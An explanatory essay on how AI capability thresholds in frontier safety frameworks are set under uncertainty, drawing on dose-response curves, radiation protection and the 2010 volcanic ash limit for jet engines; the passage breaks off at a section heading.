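# Setting AI capability thresholds when the dangerous level is unknown: lessons from volcanic ash and other safety limits

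## What is a capability threshold, and what is missing when one is set?

A capability threshold is a level of ability in an AI model that triggers a stated response, such as stronger safeguards or a decision not to release the model. Developers of the most advanced systems write these thresholds into frontier safety frameworks, published policies that state which dangerous capabilities a company tests for and what it will do if a model has them. According to the second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), most frameworks concentrate on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, advanced cyberattacks, and highly autonomous models.

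The idea dates from 2023. The research organisation METR, then called ARC Evals, developed it in talks with AI companies under the label "responsible scaling policy". Anthropic (2023) announced its own policy on 19 September and credited ARC Evals with originating the approach. METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023), a general primer, followed a week later, and OpenAI published a framework before the end of the year. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to set their own thresholds. Most of these policies remain voluntary, though a few jurisdictions have begun to turn parts of them into law.

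Under METR's definition, a responsible scaling policy specifies the level of capability that a developer can handle safely *with its current protective measures*. The threshold therefore marks the point where those measures stop being enough, and a developer with better protections could reasonably go further before stopping.

A capability threshold usually takes the form "if a model can do X, then we must do Y". Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024) works through one example. X is the ability to coach a malicious person through producing and releasing a weapon of mass destruction. The person has a college education, perhaps $50,000 and six months, and no deep expertise. The model has the capability if its advice would give that person a substantial chance of success, for instance more than 10 percent. Y is to release the model only in ways that reliably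 prevent a determined user from getting such advice, and to store its weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) only where terrorists would be very unlikely to obtain them. A developer that cannot do this should not deploy the model or even keep it.

Part of the appeal of such a commitment is that people who disagree about AI can both accept it. Someone who expects the capability next year expects real safeguards next year, while a sceptic expects to pay for some tests and little else. But agreeing on the form of the commitment does not settle which number to use. The 10 percent in the example is an illustration, and no calculation supports choosing it over 1 or 30 percent.

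A developer can still release a model that crosses a capability threshold. The Frontier Model Forum is an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. Its *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025) says that once a model has the capability, the developer asks whether the safeguards make it acceptable to deploy the model or train it further.

### Compute, capability and risk

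A developer or a regulator can set a limit on any of three quantities. A compute threshold limits the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The European Union's AI Act, for example, presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 operations. Anyone with the training records can check whether a model exceeds such a limit, and a developer can forecast the figure before training starts. But compute is a poor guide to danger, so a compute threshold is best used as a first filter. Frontier Model Forum's *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* points out that better algorithms can produce a risky model with less computation, so a compute threshold may miss small dangerous models while making evaluators examine many large harmless ones.

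A risk threshold is a limit on the probability or expected amount of harm, whatever the model's abilities. Expected harm is the sum of each possible harm's size multiplied by its probability. Other industries have used such limits for decades. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) cites the American aviation rule that failures preventing continued safe flight and landing should occur no more than once in a billion flight-hours. In the British nuclear industry, the yearly risk of death that a plant poses to a member of the public is unacceptable above one in 10,000 and "broadly acceptable" below one in a million.

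Capability thresholds are a compromise between thresholds based on computation and thresholds based on risk. Capabilities are more closely related to harm than computation is, and a laboratory can test for them, whereas estimates of AI risk are still highly unreliable. This is why capability thresholds became the most common kind.

The drawback of this compromise is that the harm from a given ability depends on factors outside the model. Koessler and colleagues list the number of malicious actors, their skill and willingness, and how well society has prepared. They also found that companies setting capability thresholds mostly asked whether a capability *could* lead to large-scale harm and gave less attention to how likely that was. Two years later, Bengio and colleagues still found that frameworks, unlike safety rules in aviation or nuclear power, typically contain no explicit quantitative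 risk threshold. A company can therefore promise to act at a certain level of ability without saying how much harm it expects at that level or just below it.

### Dose and response

Toxicologists call that relation the dose-response curve. It shows how the probability or severity of harm changes with the size of the dose. A dose is how much of a hazard reaches the thing it can harm. For volcanic ash in a jet engine, the dose is the concentration of ash multiplied by the time the engine spends in it. According to the United States Environmental Protection Agency's guide *Conducting a Human Health Risk Assessment*, the curve's shape varies with the hazard, the kind of harm, and the person or animal exposed. Three simple shapes show why the shape matters when choosing a limit.

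With a true threshold, there is no harm up to some dose, and harm begins above it. The best limit is that dose minus a safety margin to cover uncertainty about where it lies. Lowering the limit further costs money without preventing any harm.

If harm rises in a straight line from zero dose, no dose is entirely safe, and each unit of dose removed prevents the same amount of harm. EPA assumes this relationship by default for carcinogens when it knows too little about how they cause cancer, and multiplies exposure by the slope of the line to get the risk. The line has no threshold at which to set a limit, so the best limit is where removing one more unit would cost more than the harm it prevents. That point depends on prices as well as biology, so a cheaper filter is a reason to lower the limit.

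An S-curve is nearly flat at low doses, climbs steeply over a short range and flattens again near the top. In an invented example, the probability of harm at dose *d* is 1/(1 + (*m*/*d*)^8), where *m* is the dose that harms half of those exposed. The probability is about 0.4 percent at half of *m* and 14 percent at 80 percent of *m*, so a 60 percent increase in dose multiplies the harm by 37. If harm rose in a straight line from zero, the same increase would multiply it by 1.6. The best limit on an S-curve lies on the flat stretch before the climb, and the safety margin matters a great deal because setting the limit slightly too high does far more damage than setting it slightly too low.

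An S-curve can also be made up of many true thresholds. If each person tolerates a dose up to a personal limit, and those limits differ, the share of the population harmed will often follow an S-curve as the dose increases. Regulators therefore generally try to keep exposure below the threshold of the most sensitive person, rather than that of the average person.

Nobody has measured the corresponding curve from an AI model's capability to large-scale harm, and its shape probably differs from one danger to another. Building a weapon takes many steps, all of which must succeed. Suppose there are ten independent steps, with no second attempts. If a model raises the chance of success at each step from 50 to 80 percent, the chance of finishing rises from 0.1 percent to 11 percent. That curve is steep, so it makes sense to place a trigger before the climb. Online fraud may be closer to a straight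 line, since every improvement in a model helps some criminals a little. The Carnegie Endowment concedes that if-then commitments suit a small number of discrete catastrophes better than risks that build up over many smaller incidents, as one would expect if the second kind of risk has no obvious place for a trigger.

Capability is also only part of the dose. The other part is exposure, which means who can use a model, how widely and under what safeguards. A model has the same abilities whether it is available to three vetted laboratories or to the public, but the exposure is very different. A capability threshold that leaves out exposure is like an ash concentration limit set without considering how long the aircraft flies through the ash.

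### Setting a limit before the curve is known

People who set limits usually can't measure the curve first. Data tend to cover only part of the range of doses, and EPA notes that animal experiments often use doses much higher than people would encounter, so someone has to extrapolate to lower doses and from animals to people. For AI, the decisive experiment can't be run, because it would mean giving novices a model and a laboratory and seeing how many made and released a weapon. Meanwhile the activity continues, and choosing to have no limit is equivalent to setting a very high one.

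Radiation protection has long faced this problem. American rules assume that risk rises in a straight line with dose, which specialists call the linear no-threshold model. In 2015 petitioners asked the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) to abandon the model. Baran (2021), in *Commissioner Baran's Comments on SECY-19-0008*, records that the Commission's staff found no scientific consensus on the risk from low doses but still recommended denying the petitions. The Commission denied them in August 2021, in NRC's *Linear No-Threshold Model and Standards for Protection Against Radiation* (2021). In May 2025 an executive order called the model "flawed", and the Commission again declined to drop it. Its reason, Pappas (2026) reports in *How could loosened radiation exposure rules affect public health?*, was that no alternative had enough agreement behind it to be ready for use in regulation. The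 Commission needed some curve to write a rule, and it could use the one with the fewest objections against it without believing that it was right.

Bengio and colleagues call the AI version an "evidence dilemma" because acting too early can entrench ineffective measures, while waiting for conclusive data can leave society exposed.

### Four meanings of "threshold"

Arguments about limits often go wrong because the word "threshold" can mean any of four different levels. Radiation near American nuclear plants illustrates all four. The average American receives a dose of about 620 millirem a year from all sources, and a coast-to-coast flight adds about 3.5.

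| Meaning | Radiation and the public | AI models |
|---|---|---|
| Level where harm begins | Zero, if the straight line is right | Unknown |
| Legal or promised limit | 100 millirem a year above background | The capability threshold in a developer's framework |
| Level where a warning sounds | 25 millirem a year in the NRC's 2026 proposal; below it, operators need not try to reduce the dose further | A test score, set lower on purpose, that prompts a closer look or early safeguards |
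| Smallest level anyone can detect | A few millirem for the dose itself; a few hundred before extra cancers stand out from the rest | The smallest difference in ability that a test can reveal |

Ideally, the detection level would be lowest, followed by the warning level and then the limit, with the harmful level well above all three. Radiation doesn't follow this order, because the legal limit is below the doses at which researchers can readily detect an effect. They could hardly use health records from around a plant to check whether 100 millirem is the right number, so the limit depends on an assumed curve relating dose to harm.

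The most common mistake is probably to confuse what can be detected with what is harmful. Toxicologists look for the highest dose at which a study finds no significant adverse effect, but a small study can miss effects that a larger one would detect. If none of 100 animals falls ill, the true rate of illness could still be as high as about 3 percent, which would be intolerable for a chemical in drinking water. A zero-tolerance rule forbids any detectable amount of a hazard, so the legal limit becomes stricter when instruments become more sensitive, even though the hazard has not changed.

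AI tests have a similar difficulty. They generally set tasks easier than the real one, so it is reassuring when a model fails, but a pass is only weak evidence that it could do the real task. The Carnegie Endowment therefore recommends a "buffer", in which developers act when tests suggest that a capability is near rather than waiting until it is clearly present. Bengio and colleagues report that in 2025 several developers added safeguards because they could not rule out that their new models had crossed a threshold. Those decisions reflect the limits of the tests and do not establish that the models had crossed the threshold, still less that they had reached the level where harm begins.

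### The two errors and who pays for them

A limit can be too low and forbid or burden something harmless, or too high and permit harm, and these two errors hurt different people.

A limit that is too low hurts the regulated company first, then its customers. American nuclear operators must keep radiation doses "as low as reasonably achievable" even beneath the legal limit, but the health physicist Emily Caffrey told Pappas that in practice people drove doses as low as possible and "the 'reasonable' part got lost." An AI developer faces delay and lost sales, perhaps to a competitor with no such limit. Users lose too, because the knowledge that helps someone make a weapon also helps medical research. In 2023 METR also worried that tests might "constantly sound false alarms", which would make it hard for people to keep taking them seriously.

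When a limit is too high, the harm falls largely on people who had no part in choosing it. The NRC expects its 2026 proposal, which would drop the duty to keep reducing radiation doses, to save the nuclear industry $9.53 million a year. Any extra dose would go to workers and people living near the plants. The NRC estimates that 100 millirem every year raises a person's lifetime risk of dying of cancer from 20 percent to 20.35 percent. With AI, those who benefit from a high limit are even more separate from those it harms, because the victims of an attack may never have used the model, and the developer that gains from the limit usually also sets it.

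If a limit is too high, an accident may eventually reveal the mistake, although a rare catastrophe could take many years to happen and would do terrible harm. No such event occurs when a limit is too low, so the people it holds back can only argue that exceeding it would have been safe.

Aviation is an unusually useful comparison because regulators had to set a limit within days, with most of the dose-response curve unknown. In April 2010, with much of Europe's airspace closed, they replaced a rule of avoiding all volcanic ash with a numerical limit. Engineers and regulators then spent years testing and revising that limit, which left a record of how a hurried limit fared.

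## How did aviation go from avoiding all ash to a concentration limit?

On 24 June 1982, a British Airways Boeing 747 bound for Auckland flew into ash from Indonesia's Galunggung volcano, and all four engines stopped. It glided from 37,000 feet down to 13,500 before the pilot could restart them, and one then failed again. On 15 December 1989, a KLM 747 approaching Anchorage flew into ash from Alaska's Mount Redoubt and also lost all four engines. It dropped 14,000 feet before they restarted, and the damage reportedly cost more than $80 million. Theresa Villiers, a British transport minister, used both flights to explain the danger to MPs, according to Parallel Parliament's *Volcanic Ash (Impact on Aviation) Debate* (2010).

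The engines stopped because ash melted inside them. *Volcanic Ash*, a report for Britain's Institution of Mechanical Engineers (Smith, Brown and colleagues, 2010), puts the melting point of ash at about 1,100°C, well below the temperature of the burning gas in a modern jet engine. The molten ash sticks to the turbine and can block the tiny holes that feed cooling air over the blades. Both crews could restart because the deposit cracked as the engines cooled, and the airflow then blew it clear. Having four engines gave little protection because all four took in the same air.

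The aviation industry responded by setting up nine Volcanic Ash Advisory Centres to track ash clouds around the world. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the United Nations agency for aviation, told operators to avoid all ash. *A history of ash and aviation*, from Britain's Civil Aviation Authority (CAA), quotes the guidance: "regardless of ash concentration — avoid, avoid, avoid." *The thermal stability of Eyjafjallajökull ash versus turbine ingestion test sands* (Kueppers et al., 2014) traces this zero-tolerance rule to a 1991 symposium in Seattle. The rule was adopted mainly because engineers then knew little about how much ash an engine could take. Aircraft could already fly through mineral sand up to a permitted concentration, but nobody had worked out an equivalent figure for ash.

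For almost twenty years this hardly mattered, because most eruptions happen under airspace with little traffic and many ash clouds are short-lived, so an airline could usually obey the rule by taking a longer route. Because avoiding ash was so easy, nobody had much reason to find out what thin, widely dispersed ash does to an engine. Smith and colleagues note that most research dealt with flight through the plume near the volcano, and that engine makers had not defined an ash density above which their engines were at risk.

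### Six days in April 2010

Eyjafjallajökull, a volcano in Iceland, began erupting on 20 March 2010 with little effect on aviation. On 14 April the eruption became far more explosive. Magma was now rising through ice, which cooled it so quickly that it shattered into fine particles. Fine particles stay in the air longer than coarse ones, and the jet stream carried these over Europe.

Ash reached Scottish airspace early on 15 April. At noon NATS, the company that runs British air traffic control, stopped clearing flights into contaminated air, and other countries did the same as the cloud spread. ICAO's *Summary of the Accomplishments of the International Volcanic Ash Task Force* (2012) records that 75 percent of the European network closed. Airlines could no longer fly around the ash, because it lay over the airports where they had to take off and land. Although no new evidence about engines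 had emerged, the rule of avoiding all ash had become very expensive to follow.

FlightGlobal, an aviation news service, put the airlines' losses at $1.7 billion over the six days. Smith and colleagues counted more than 100,000 grounded flights in 33 countries during April and May and five million stranded travellers, and put the cost to the European economy at €1.5 to 2.5 billion. *Global catastrophic risk from lower magnitude volcanic eruptions* gives a worldwide loss of $5 billion, the highest on record for any eruption. The 1991 eruption of Mount Pinatubo, in the Philippines, was about 100 times larger but cost about $374 million at the time. The 2010 totals measure different things and are imprecise, but they are all large enough to explain why the rule came under attack within days.

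Bridget Hutter and Sally Lloyd-Bostock, sociologists at the London School of Economics, later interviewed senior staff at the regulators, the Met Office (Britain's weather service) and two airlines. Breaking Travel News' *New study reveals economic pressures during 2010 ash cloud* reports their finding that press coverage first focused on the danger to aircraft, but the travel industry soon dominated it as British Airways and Virgin opposed the closure more loudly. The regulators took the blame, and the coverage largely stopped mentioning that they were following an international rule.

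The CAA meanwhile looked for a way to change the rule. According to its briefing *Volcanic Ash* (2010), on Friday 16 April the regulator set up international conference calls with almost 100 organisations, including aircraft and engine makers, airlines, weather services, geologists and other regulators. It asked whether aircraft could safely fly through slightly denser ash than the ICAO guidance allowed. The engine makers' answer was decisive, because only they could say what their engines would tolerate. General Electric, Pratt & Whitney, Rolls-Royce and Snecma were monitoring the data, according to the Science Media Centre, a British press office for scientists.

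After the first call, on Saturday, flights still had no prospect of resuming. On Sunday the engine makers asked for more data on how much ash aircraft were likely to meet. Six lasers on the ground were already detecting ash overhead, and a Dornier 228 aircraft was measuring its density. The CAA now had the Dornier fly ahead of a British Airways jet carrying no passengers. Engineers examined engines closely before and after such flights to look for any link between ash density and damage.

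By Monday 19 April, overnight work in the United States had suggested that a solution might be possible, and the latest Dornier flights had found only low levels of ash. The engine makers still had "no uniform agreement" about changing the tolerance level and had not yet given final approval for flight through any ash. On the same day, European transport ministers agreed to divide the sky into three bands according to ash density, although Europe did not yet have a concentration figure for the new rule.

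The makers agreed on a number the following afternoon. Forty-five minutes later, at 5:30 p.m. on Tuesday 20 April, the CAA's board met in emergency session and accepted 2 milligrams of ash per cubic metre of air as the safety limit. British airspace reopened at 10 p.m., and nine engine manufacturers publicly backed the decision. Three of the first flights into Heathrow reported a smell of sulphur, a sign that they had passed through or near the ash. Earlier on 20 April, the CAA had still said in an update on the closure that the makers' guidance was not to expose engines to any ash (CAA, 2010).

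### Where the 2 milligrams came from

Kueppers and colleagues describe the limit of 2 milligrams as a value chosen between two reference points. The lower one, taken from military engines, was the concentration of mineral sand in which jets were known to fly safely. The upper one was the concentration of ash that had stopped the engines in 1982 and 1989. Nobody had measured the ash around those two aircraft, so engineers had to estimate its concentration from the damage. Rory Clarkson, an engineer at Rolls-Royce, says in *The Impact Volcanic Ash has on Jet Engines* (2013) that the 2010 estimates were calculated from how much the ash had worn away the compressor and how much had built up in the turbine.

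Both reference points were unreliable. Sand is mostly crystalline quartz, which melts above 1,700°C, whereas volcanic ash contains glass that can soften and stick at about 700°C. An engine that copes well with sand may therefore still clog with the same amount of ash. For the upper point, Kueppers and colleagues report that, according to the risk specialist W. Aspinall, the 2010 estimate for Galunggung was much too high. If the engines failed in thinner ash than estimated, the safety margin above 2 milligrams was smaller than the engine makers believed when they agreed to that limit.

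The weekend's flights showed how much ash was in the sky, and that an engine could pass through a little of it without obvious harm, but they could not show at what concentration serious damage begins. This evidence was mostly about exposure, but it may well have been enough to persuade the manufacturers, since endorsing 2 milligrams is less risky if most aircraft will encounter far less.

Andrew Haines, the CAA's chief executive, sounded more confident the next day. In a statement on the reopening (CAA, 2010), he said that the decision rested on "robust scientific evidence" and that the regulator had "achieved what often takes years in 96 hours". A chart in Clarkson's *Ash deposition and what damage this can cause the engine* (2016) labels the same limit "A number agreed in 2010". Clarkson's description is more accurate, because the CAA had evidence from well below and well above the limit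 but very little from around 2 milligrams itself.

The limit also left out exposure time, although the dose depends on both concentration and time. Four hours at 1 milligram per cubic metre deliver twice as much ash as one hour at 2 milligrams per cubic metre, yet an airline could legally fly at the lower concentration for any length of time.

Accounts differ on how far the airlines' anger shaped the limit. Haines denied that airlines had pushed the CAA into anything and said that the regulator had led the way. Kueppers and colleagues write that the request to engine makers for a figure was made under pressure from airlines and the media. IFALPA, the international pilots' federation, says in *Operations in the presence of volcanic contamination* that European ministers adopted 2 milligrams under economic pressure, when no clear threshold for dangerous ash was known. In Aviation Week's *Airbus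 statement over volcanic ash study*, Airbus gives "business continuity for airline customers" as a reason for seeking a common position.

It seems clear that the pressure explains the speed, since there had been no comparable hurry in the previous nineteen years and the science had not suddenly improved. It is much less clear that the pressure made the limit higher than engineers would otherwise have chosen. The makers held out through three conference calls while their customers were losing large amounts of money, and they had their own reasons for caution, since an engine failure would have been their problem too.

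### Three bands, and then a fourth

The new system set different rules for different concentrations of ash. Below 0.2 milligrams per cubic metre, airlines could operate normally. Between 0.2 and 2 milligrams, they could fly if they assessed the risks themselves, inspected aircraft for ash damage before and after each flight, and reported any encounter with ash. Above 2 milligrams, they could not fly. Regulators could therefore allow flights at 1.9 milligrams without treating that concentration as harmless, and the inspections gave them a chance to learn whether allowing those flights was a mistake.

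| Forecast ash (mg per cubic metre) | From 20 April 2010 | From 18 May 2010 | Grímsvötn eruption, May 2011 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.2 | Normal flying | Normal flying | Normal flying |
| 0.2 to 2 | Flying with extra checks | Flying with extra checks | Flying with a risk assessment |
| 2 to 4 | No flying | Flying for a limited time, with a safety case | Flying with a safety case |
| Above 4 | No flying | No flying | Flying with a safety case |

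The ash came back less than two weeks after the reopening. From 3 to 5 May it exceeded 2 milligrams per cubic metre over parts of the United Kingdom, and airports closed in Scotland and Northern Ireland. Over the weekend of 8 and 9 May, a large no-fly zone west of Ireland disrupted transatlantic traffic, and dense ash also closed airports in southern and central Europe. The closures in Britain were smaller and much shorter than in April, but they showed that regulators would enforce the limit even when it was inconvenient.

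Regulators also began to relax the rules around the 2-milligram limit. Eurocontrol, the European air traffic body, had added a buffer of 60 nautical miles (111 kilometres) around each no-fly zone, to stay in place until evidence showed it was unnecessary. After two more weeks of data, the CAA decided that the buffer was unnecessary and announced the change on 10 May. FlightGlobal reported that the British and Irish authorities removed the "arbitrary" buffer at midnight on 11 May. Airlines had been flying near the ash for three weeks without any reported damage to engines or airframes. Dropping the buffer opened more sky without changing the limit.

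This did not satisfy the airlines. In mid-May the ash disrupted Gatwick and Heathrow, and the Association of European Airlines said its members had "lost confidence" in the London advisory centre's information, FlightGlobal reported. The association argued that thousands of flights had shown no sign of ash, so a forecast alone should not be enough to close airspace. AINonline's *Volcanic ash imposing new layer ops mx concerns* (2010) describes a public argument between the CAA and airlines over the modelling. ICAO's task force later judged the forecasts to be uncertain by at least a factor of ten in either direction, which supported the airlines' doubts but also meant that air with a forecast of 1 milligram could just as well contain 10.

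Many airlines wanted Europe to copy the United States, where the rules looked more flexible, but the American regulator warned Europe against adopting its practices unchanged. Alaska Airlines, for example, had more freedom to make its own decisions when ash was present because it regularly trained its crews for ash encounters. In practice it was also stricter than the Europeans, since by its own account it would not even taxi when it knew there was ash in the air.

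On 13 May the CAA held a conference with more than 100 representatives of airlines, manufacturers, airports and European bodies. Four days later it announced a fourth band, the Time Limited Zone, for concentrations between 2 and 4 milligrams. From noon on 18 May, an airline could fly there for a limited time, but only if it had presented a safety case with the agreement of its aircraft and engine makers. A safety case is a written argument, with evidence, that an activity is safe enough under stated conditions. The regional airline Flybe was the first to qualify.

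According to the CAA's account, reproduced in Business Traveller, the evidence consisted of measurements from a month of test flights, data from earlier eruptions and further analysis by manufacturers. Haines insisted that the regulator would not listen to people who in effect said "let's suck it and see". Still, the limit had doubled in 27 days, from 2 to 4 milligrams. Airliners in normal service had been avoiding air with a forecast above 2 milligrams, so their clean record was little evidence that flying at 4 was safe. The decision must have rested mostly on the manufacturers' analysis and on a new cap on the time an engine spent in the ash, since a short flight at 4 milligrams can deliver a smaller dose than a long one at 2.

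Villiers told MPs in June that the permitted concentration had risen twentyfold since the start of the crisis. A twentieth of the 4-milligram limit is 0.2 milligrams, which suggests that "zero" had meant about 0.2 milligrams in practice. Forecasters need some number to draw the edge of a cloud on a map. ICAO's task force later estimated that, under good conditions, satellites could detect ash down to about the same concentration in a cloud one kilometre thick. Like other zero-tolerance rules, the ban probably covered only what someone could detect or forecast.

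### Grímsvötn and the airline safety case

Grímsvötn, another Icelandic volcano, erupted in May 2011. This time every airline that wanted to fly in medium-density ash (2 to 4 milligrams) or high-density ash (above 4) needed a safety case. According to CAA's *Managing ash in UK airspace*, the airline must show that it understands the hazard and its own limitations, and that it has sound procedures for dealing with them, such as extra crew training, more maintenance inspections, and instructions for pilots who encounter ash. Aircraft and engine makers advise on how much ash their products can tolerate. The airline then submits the case to its national regulator, which can accept or refuse it.

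Under the CAA's arrangements, some airlines with accepted safety cases may enter even an area where the forecast is above 4 milligrams, as long as they are satisfied that no high-density ash is actually there when they fly. How much an airline has to prove now depends on the forecast concentration, and much of the work of proving it has moved from the regulator to the airline.

Airlines cancelled about 900 of the roughly 90,000 flights due in Europe from 23 to 25 May 2011. The CAA presents this as a success for the new system, which is probably partly right. But the disruption from Grímsvötn lasted only a few days and affected much less of British airspace than the 2010 eruption had, so the old rule would also have caused less disruption in 2011.

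On 24 May Ryanair flew a Boeing 737 around Scotland, found no ash on the aircraft afterwards and called for flights to resume. According to FlightGlobal, the CAA replied that the aircraft had no equipment to detect high levels of ash, and that radar readings suggested it had never entered the area where they were forecast. Without knowing how much ash an aircraft flew through, no one can use its clean engines as evidence about ash.

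### Overreaction or sound precaution?

Critics of the April closure can quote the CAA, which wrote in its May briefing that zero tolerance "was not based on hard scientific evidence". KLM, Lufthansa, Air France, British Airways and Airbus also made test flights through the affected region, and FlightGlobal described their experience as "universally benign". Smith and colleagues counted more than 126 encounters with ash since 1935, none of which had ended in a crash caused by engine failure. And if most of the airspace was safe under a 2-milligram limit on 21 April, much of it was presumably also safe on 16 April, when it was closed.

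Defenders of zero tolerance start with what regulators knew on 15 April. That day five Finnish air force F-18 fighters flew from a base north of Helsinki, and a later inspection found what looked like severe ash damage in some of their engines. The Dornier later measured ash in some sectors at levels that would have endangered aircraft. Michael Fabian, a professor of mechanical engineering, told FlightGlobal that damage from mild or moderate ash might build up over time and was hard to detect. If so, a clean inspection after one flight is weak evidence that flying through the ash was safe. Kueppers and colleagues, who criticise the 2-milligram limit, think that enforcing zero tolerance "undoubtedly avoided hazardous ash encounters".

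The test flights were also too few to support the conclusions airlines drew from them. Europe had about 30,000 flights a day in 2011. If ash had stopped the engines of only one flight in 10,000, that would have been three flights a day, and a few dozen test flights would almost certainly have missed the danger. Engine inspections are more informative than a count of safe landings, but they could not reveal much about ash denser than the aircraft had flown through.

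The defenders have the better case for the first days. On 15 April the engine makers were still advising against flying in any ash at all, and a regulator that overruled them would have been guessing at a safe level while planes carried passengers. It is harder to say how long that defence holds. Alex Bristol, a manager at NATS, thought that in a perfect world the decision might have come about 24 hours earlier, but that the work of finding an acceptable level still had to be done. If he was right, about a day of the April delay was avoidable.

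A stronger criticism concerns the years before the eruption. Hutter and Lloyd-Bostock found that many people had long considered the guidance too cautious, but that the airline industry did not take up regulators' invitation to discuss changing it. Engine makers had an economic interest in keeping ash out of their engines and making them last. The British government was no better prepared. It had received warnings about an Icelandic eruption but decided in 2009 to drop the possibility from its assessment of major risks, according to The Independent's *Government failed to act on volcanic ash threat, say MPs*.

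## Was the ash limit right, and what replaced it?

In 2017, after years of research, Rolls-Royce told airlines that its RB211 and Trent engines could safely spend two hours in air containing 2 milligrams of ash per cubic metre. The limit that regulators had hurriedly accepted in April 2010 was therefore about right for most flights, even though it was based on two misleading reference points.

### How ash stops an engine

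Air entering the core of a jet engine first passes through the compressor, where ash wears away the blades and widens the gaps around them. The air then reaches the combustor, where a flame of about 2,000°C melts some or all of the ash, according to *Volcanic ash melting under conditions relevant to ash turbine interactions* (Song, Lavallée and colleagues, 2016). The droplets hit the turbine at up to 1.25 times the speed of sound, and some of them stick.

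The deposit does most harm on the nozzle guide vanes, a ring of fixed blades at the entrance to the turbine. All the gas from the combustor passes between these vanes. As the gaps narrow, pressure builds upstream and the compressor has to work harder to keep air moving. Eventually it can't, and the airflow breaks down or even reverses. Engineers call this a surge, and it can make the engine lose its thrust. Clarkson and Simpson, who both work for Rolls-Royce, concluded in *Maximising Airspace Use During Volcanic Eruptions* that most engines would surge before ash caused any other critical failure. They also found that deposits on the vanes matter much more than worn compressor blades.

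Clarkson and Simpson think the crews in 1982 and 1989 probably restarted their engines because the aircraft had descended into air dense enough to keep the flame alight despite the blockage. Their evidence casts doubt on the usual explanation, which is that the deposit cracked as it cooled and blew away. Photographs of engines that had shut down in ash show that very little of the deposit fell off, even from an engine that had turned in cold air for about 30 minutes.

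Ash can also shorten an engine's life without stopping it. Molten ash dissolves the ceramic coating that protects the hottest metal parts, and pieces of the coating can break off when the engine cools.

Concentration alone predicts this damage poorly because deposits take time to build up. When engineers ran the same engine twice in 50 milligrams of sand and dust per cubic metre, the longer run did more damage. Tests with about 1 milligram of volcanic ash per cubic metre showed the same pattern. Concentration and time seem to matter most, but the ash's chemistry and the engine's design, condition and thrust setting also matter.

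### A chart of time against concentration

During the 2010 crisis Rolls-Royce plotted known cases of engine exposure by ash concentration, on what was later called the "Safe-to-Fly" chart. In 2012 Clarkson proposed a new chart that plots average concentration against how long the exposure lasted. Both scales are logarithmic, so exposures with the same dose lie on a straight diagonal line.

The colour of each point shows what happened to the engine:

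- Negligible damage had effectively no harmful effect.
- Long-term damage made the engine burn more fuel or wear out sooner, but it could keep flying.
- Exigent damage needed immediate attention, such as extensive cleaning, repair or removal of the engine.
- Safety implications meant a significant loss of safety margin before landing, typically because the engine lost controllable thrust or was likely to.

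Researchers had catalogued about 239 encounters between aircraft and ash, and Clarkson and Simpson suspect under-reporting of 50 percent or more. Very few records had enough information to estimate both concentration and exposure time. Even after adding engine tests on the ground, they had only 24 events, 15 involving volcanic ash and nine involving sand or dust.

They then drew a line of constant dose just below the smallest dose that could plausibly have made an engine unsafe in any of the ash events. At 2 milligrams per cubic metre, an engine would reach the line in about 50 minutes. Multiplying 0.002 grams per cubic metre by 3,000 seconds gives a dose of 6 gram-seconds per cubic metre. An engine that stays below this dose should remain safe, although it may still need expensive repairs. It would reach the line in 25 minutes at 4 milligrams per cubic metre, and in 8 hours and 20 minutes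 at 0.2 milligrams, which is longer than most Atlantic crossings.

The position of the line is an engineering judgement. Clarkson and Simpson also tried to calculate the probability of each category of damage at a given dose, using ordinal regression, a statistical method for outcomes that have an order but no numerical size. Preliminary results suggested that 24 events were too few to estimate these probabilities with the certainty that aviation decision makers generally require. The chance of failure at 6 gram-seconds is therefore unknown.

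The line looks cautious, since nine events without any safety implications lie above it, along with all eight that had confirmed or possible ones. But its position depends on the few lowest of those eight, and one unreported failure at a smaller dose would move it. The choice of dust events is also questionable. An event could qualify because the dust resembled ash, which is reasonable, or because its effect was comparable to that of a similar dose of ash. Events chosen for their effect can't serve as evidence that dust and ash do similar damage.

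### Why thin ash does less damage

If only dose mattered, ten minutes at 10 milligrams would be as bad as 100 minutes at 1 milligram. The chart suggested that engines could in fact take a larger dose when the ash was thin. Clarkson and Simpson explain this with a simple model, in which a fixed share of the incoming ash sticks to the vanes while the existing deposit slowly sheds. In simplified notation,

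d*m*/d*t* = *kc* − *λm*

where *m* is the mass of the deposit, *c* is the ash concentration, *k* describes how quickly the vanes collect ash, and *λ* is the rate of shedding. If the vanes start clean, the deposit after time *t* is (*kc*/*λ*)(1 − e^(−*λt*)).

At first this is almost equal to *kct*, so the deposit grows in proportion to the dose. Eventually it levels off at *kc*/*λ*, which depends on the concentration but not on the time. If the deposit levels off before it is large enough to cause a surge, the engine can keep flying through the ash without choking, although its compressor blades will continue to wear away. Damage from deposits therefore has a true threshold, which is a concentration rather than a dose and is well below the levels that stopped engines in the 1980s.

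Evidence that engines shed ash deposits comes from RB211 engines that encountered dense ash in the 1980s and then ran at high power in clean air. Engineers could estimate how much of the deposit had come off after about 30 minutes, 4 hours and 16 hours. In American engine tests in 2015, photographs of the vanes after exposure to 10 milligrams also suggested that the deposit had stopped or nearly stopped growing.

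Using this model, Clarkson and Simpson calculated that a typical modern engine could take a dose of about 15 gram-seconds at 5 milligrams. They proposed that dose as the limit for all concentrations between 0.2 and 5 milligrams. Aircraft would not fly in higher concentrations, and exposure to lower ones would not need to be counted. Outsiders can't fully check the calculation because Rolls-Royce treats much of the data behind it as proprietary.

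The company's 2017 declaration was close to this proposal. It allows up to 4 milligrams for one hour or 2 milligrams for two hours, according to ICAO's *Concept of Operations for Volcanic Hazard Information for International Air Navigation* (2026). Either way, the dose is 14.4 gram-seconds. The table compares this with the earlier line on the chart.

| Ash (mg per cubic metre) | Time to reach 6 gram-seconds | Time to reach 14.4 gram-seconds |
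|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 8 hours 20 minutes | 20 hours |
| 1 | 1 hour 40 minutes | 4 hours |
| 2 | 50 minutes | 2 hours |
| 4 | 25 minutes | 1 hour |

### Sand was a poor substitute for ash

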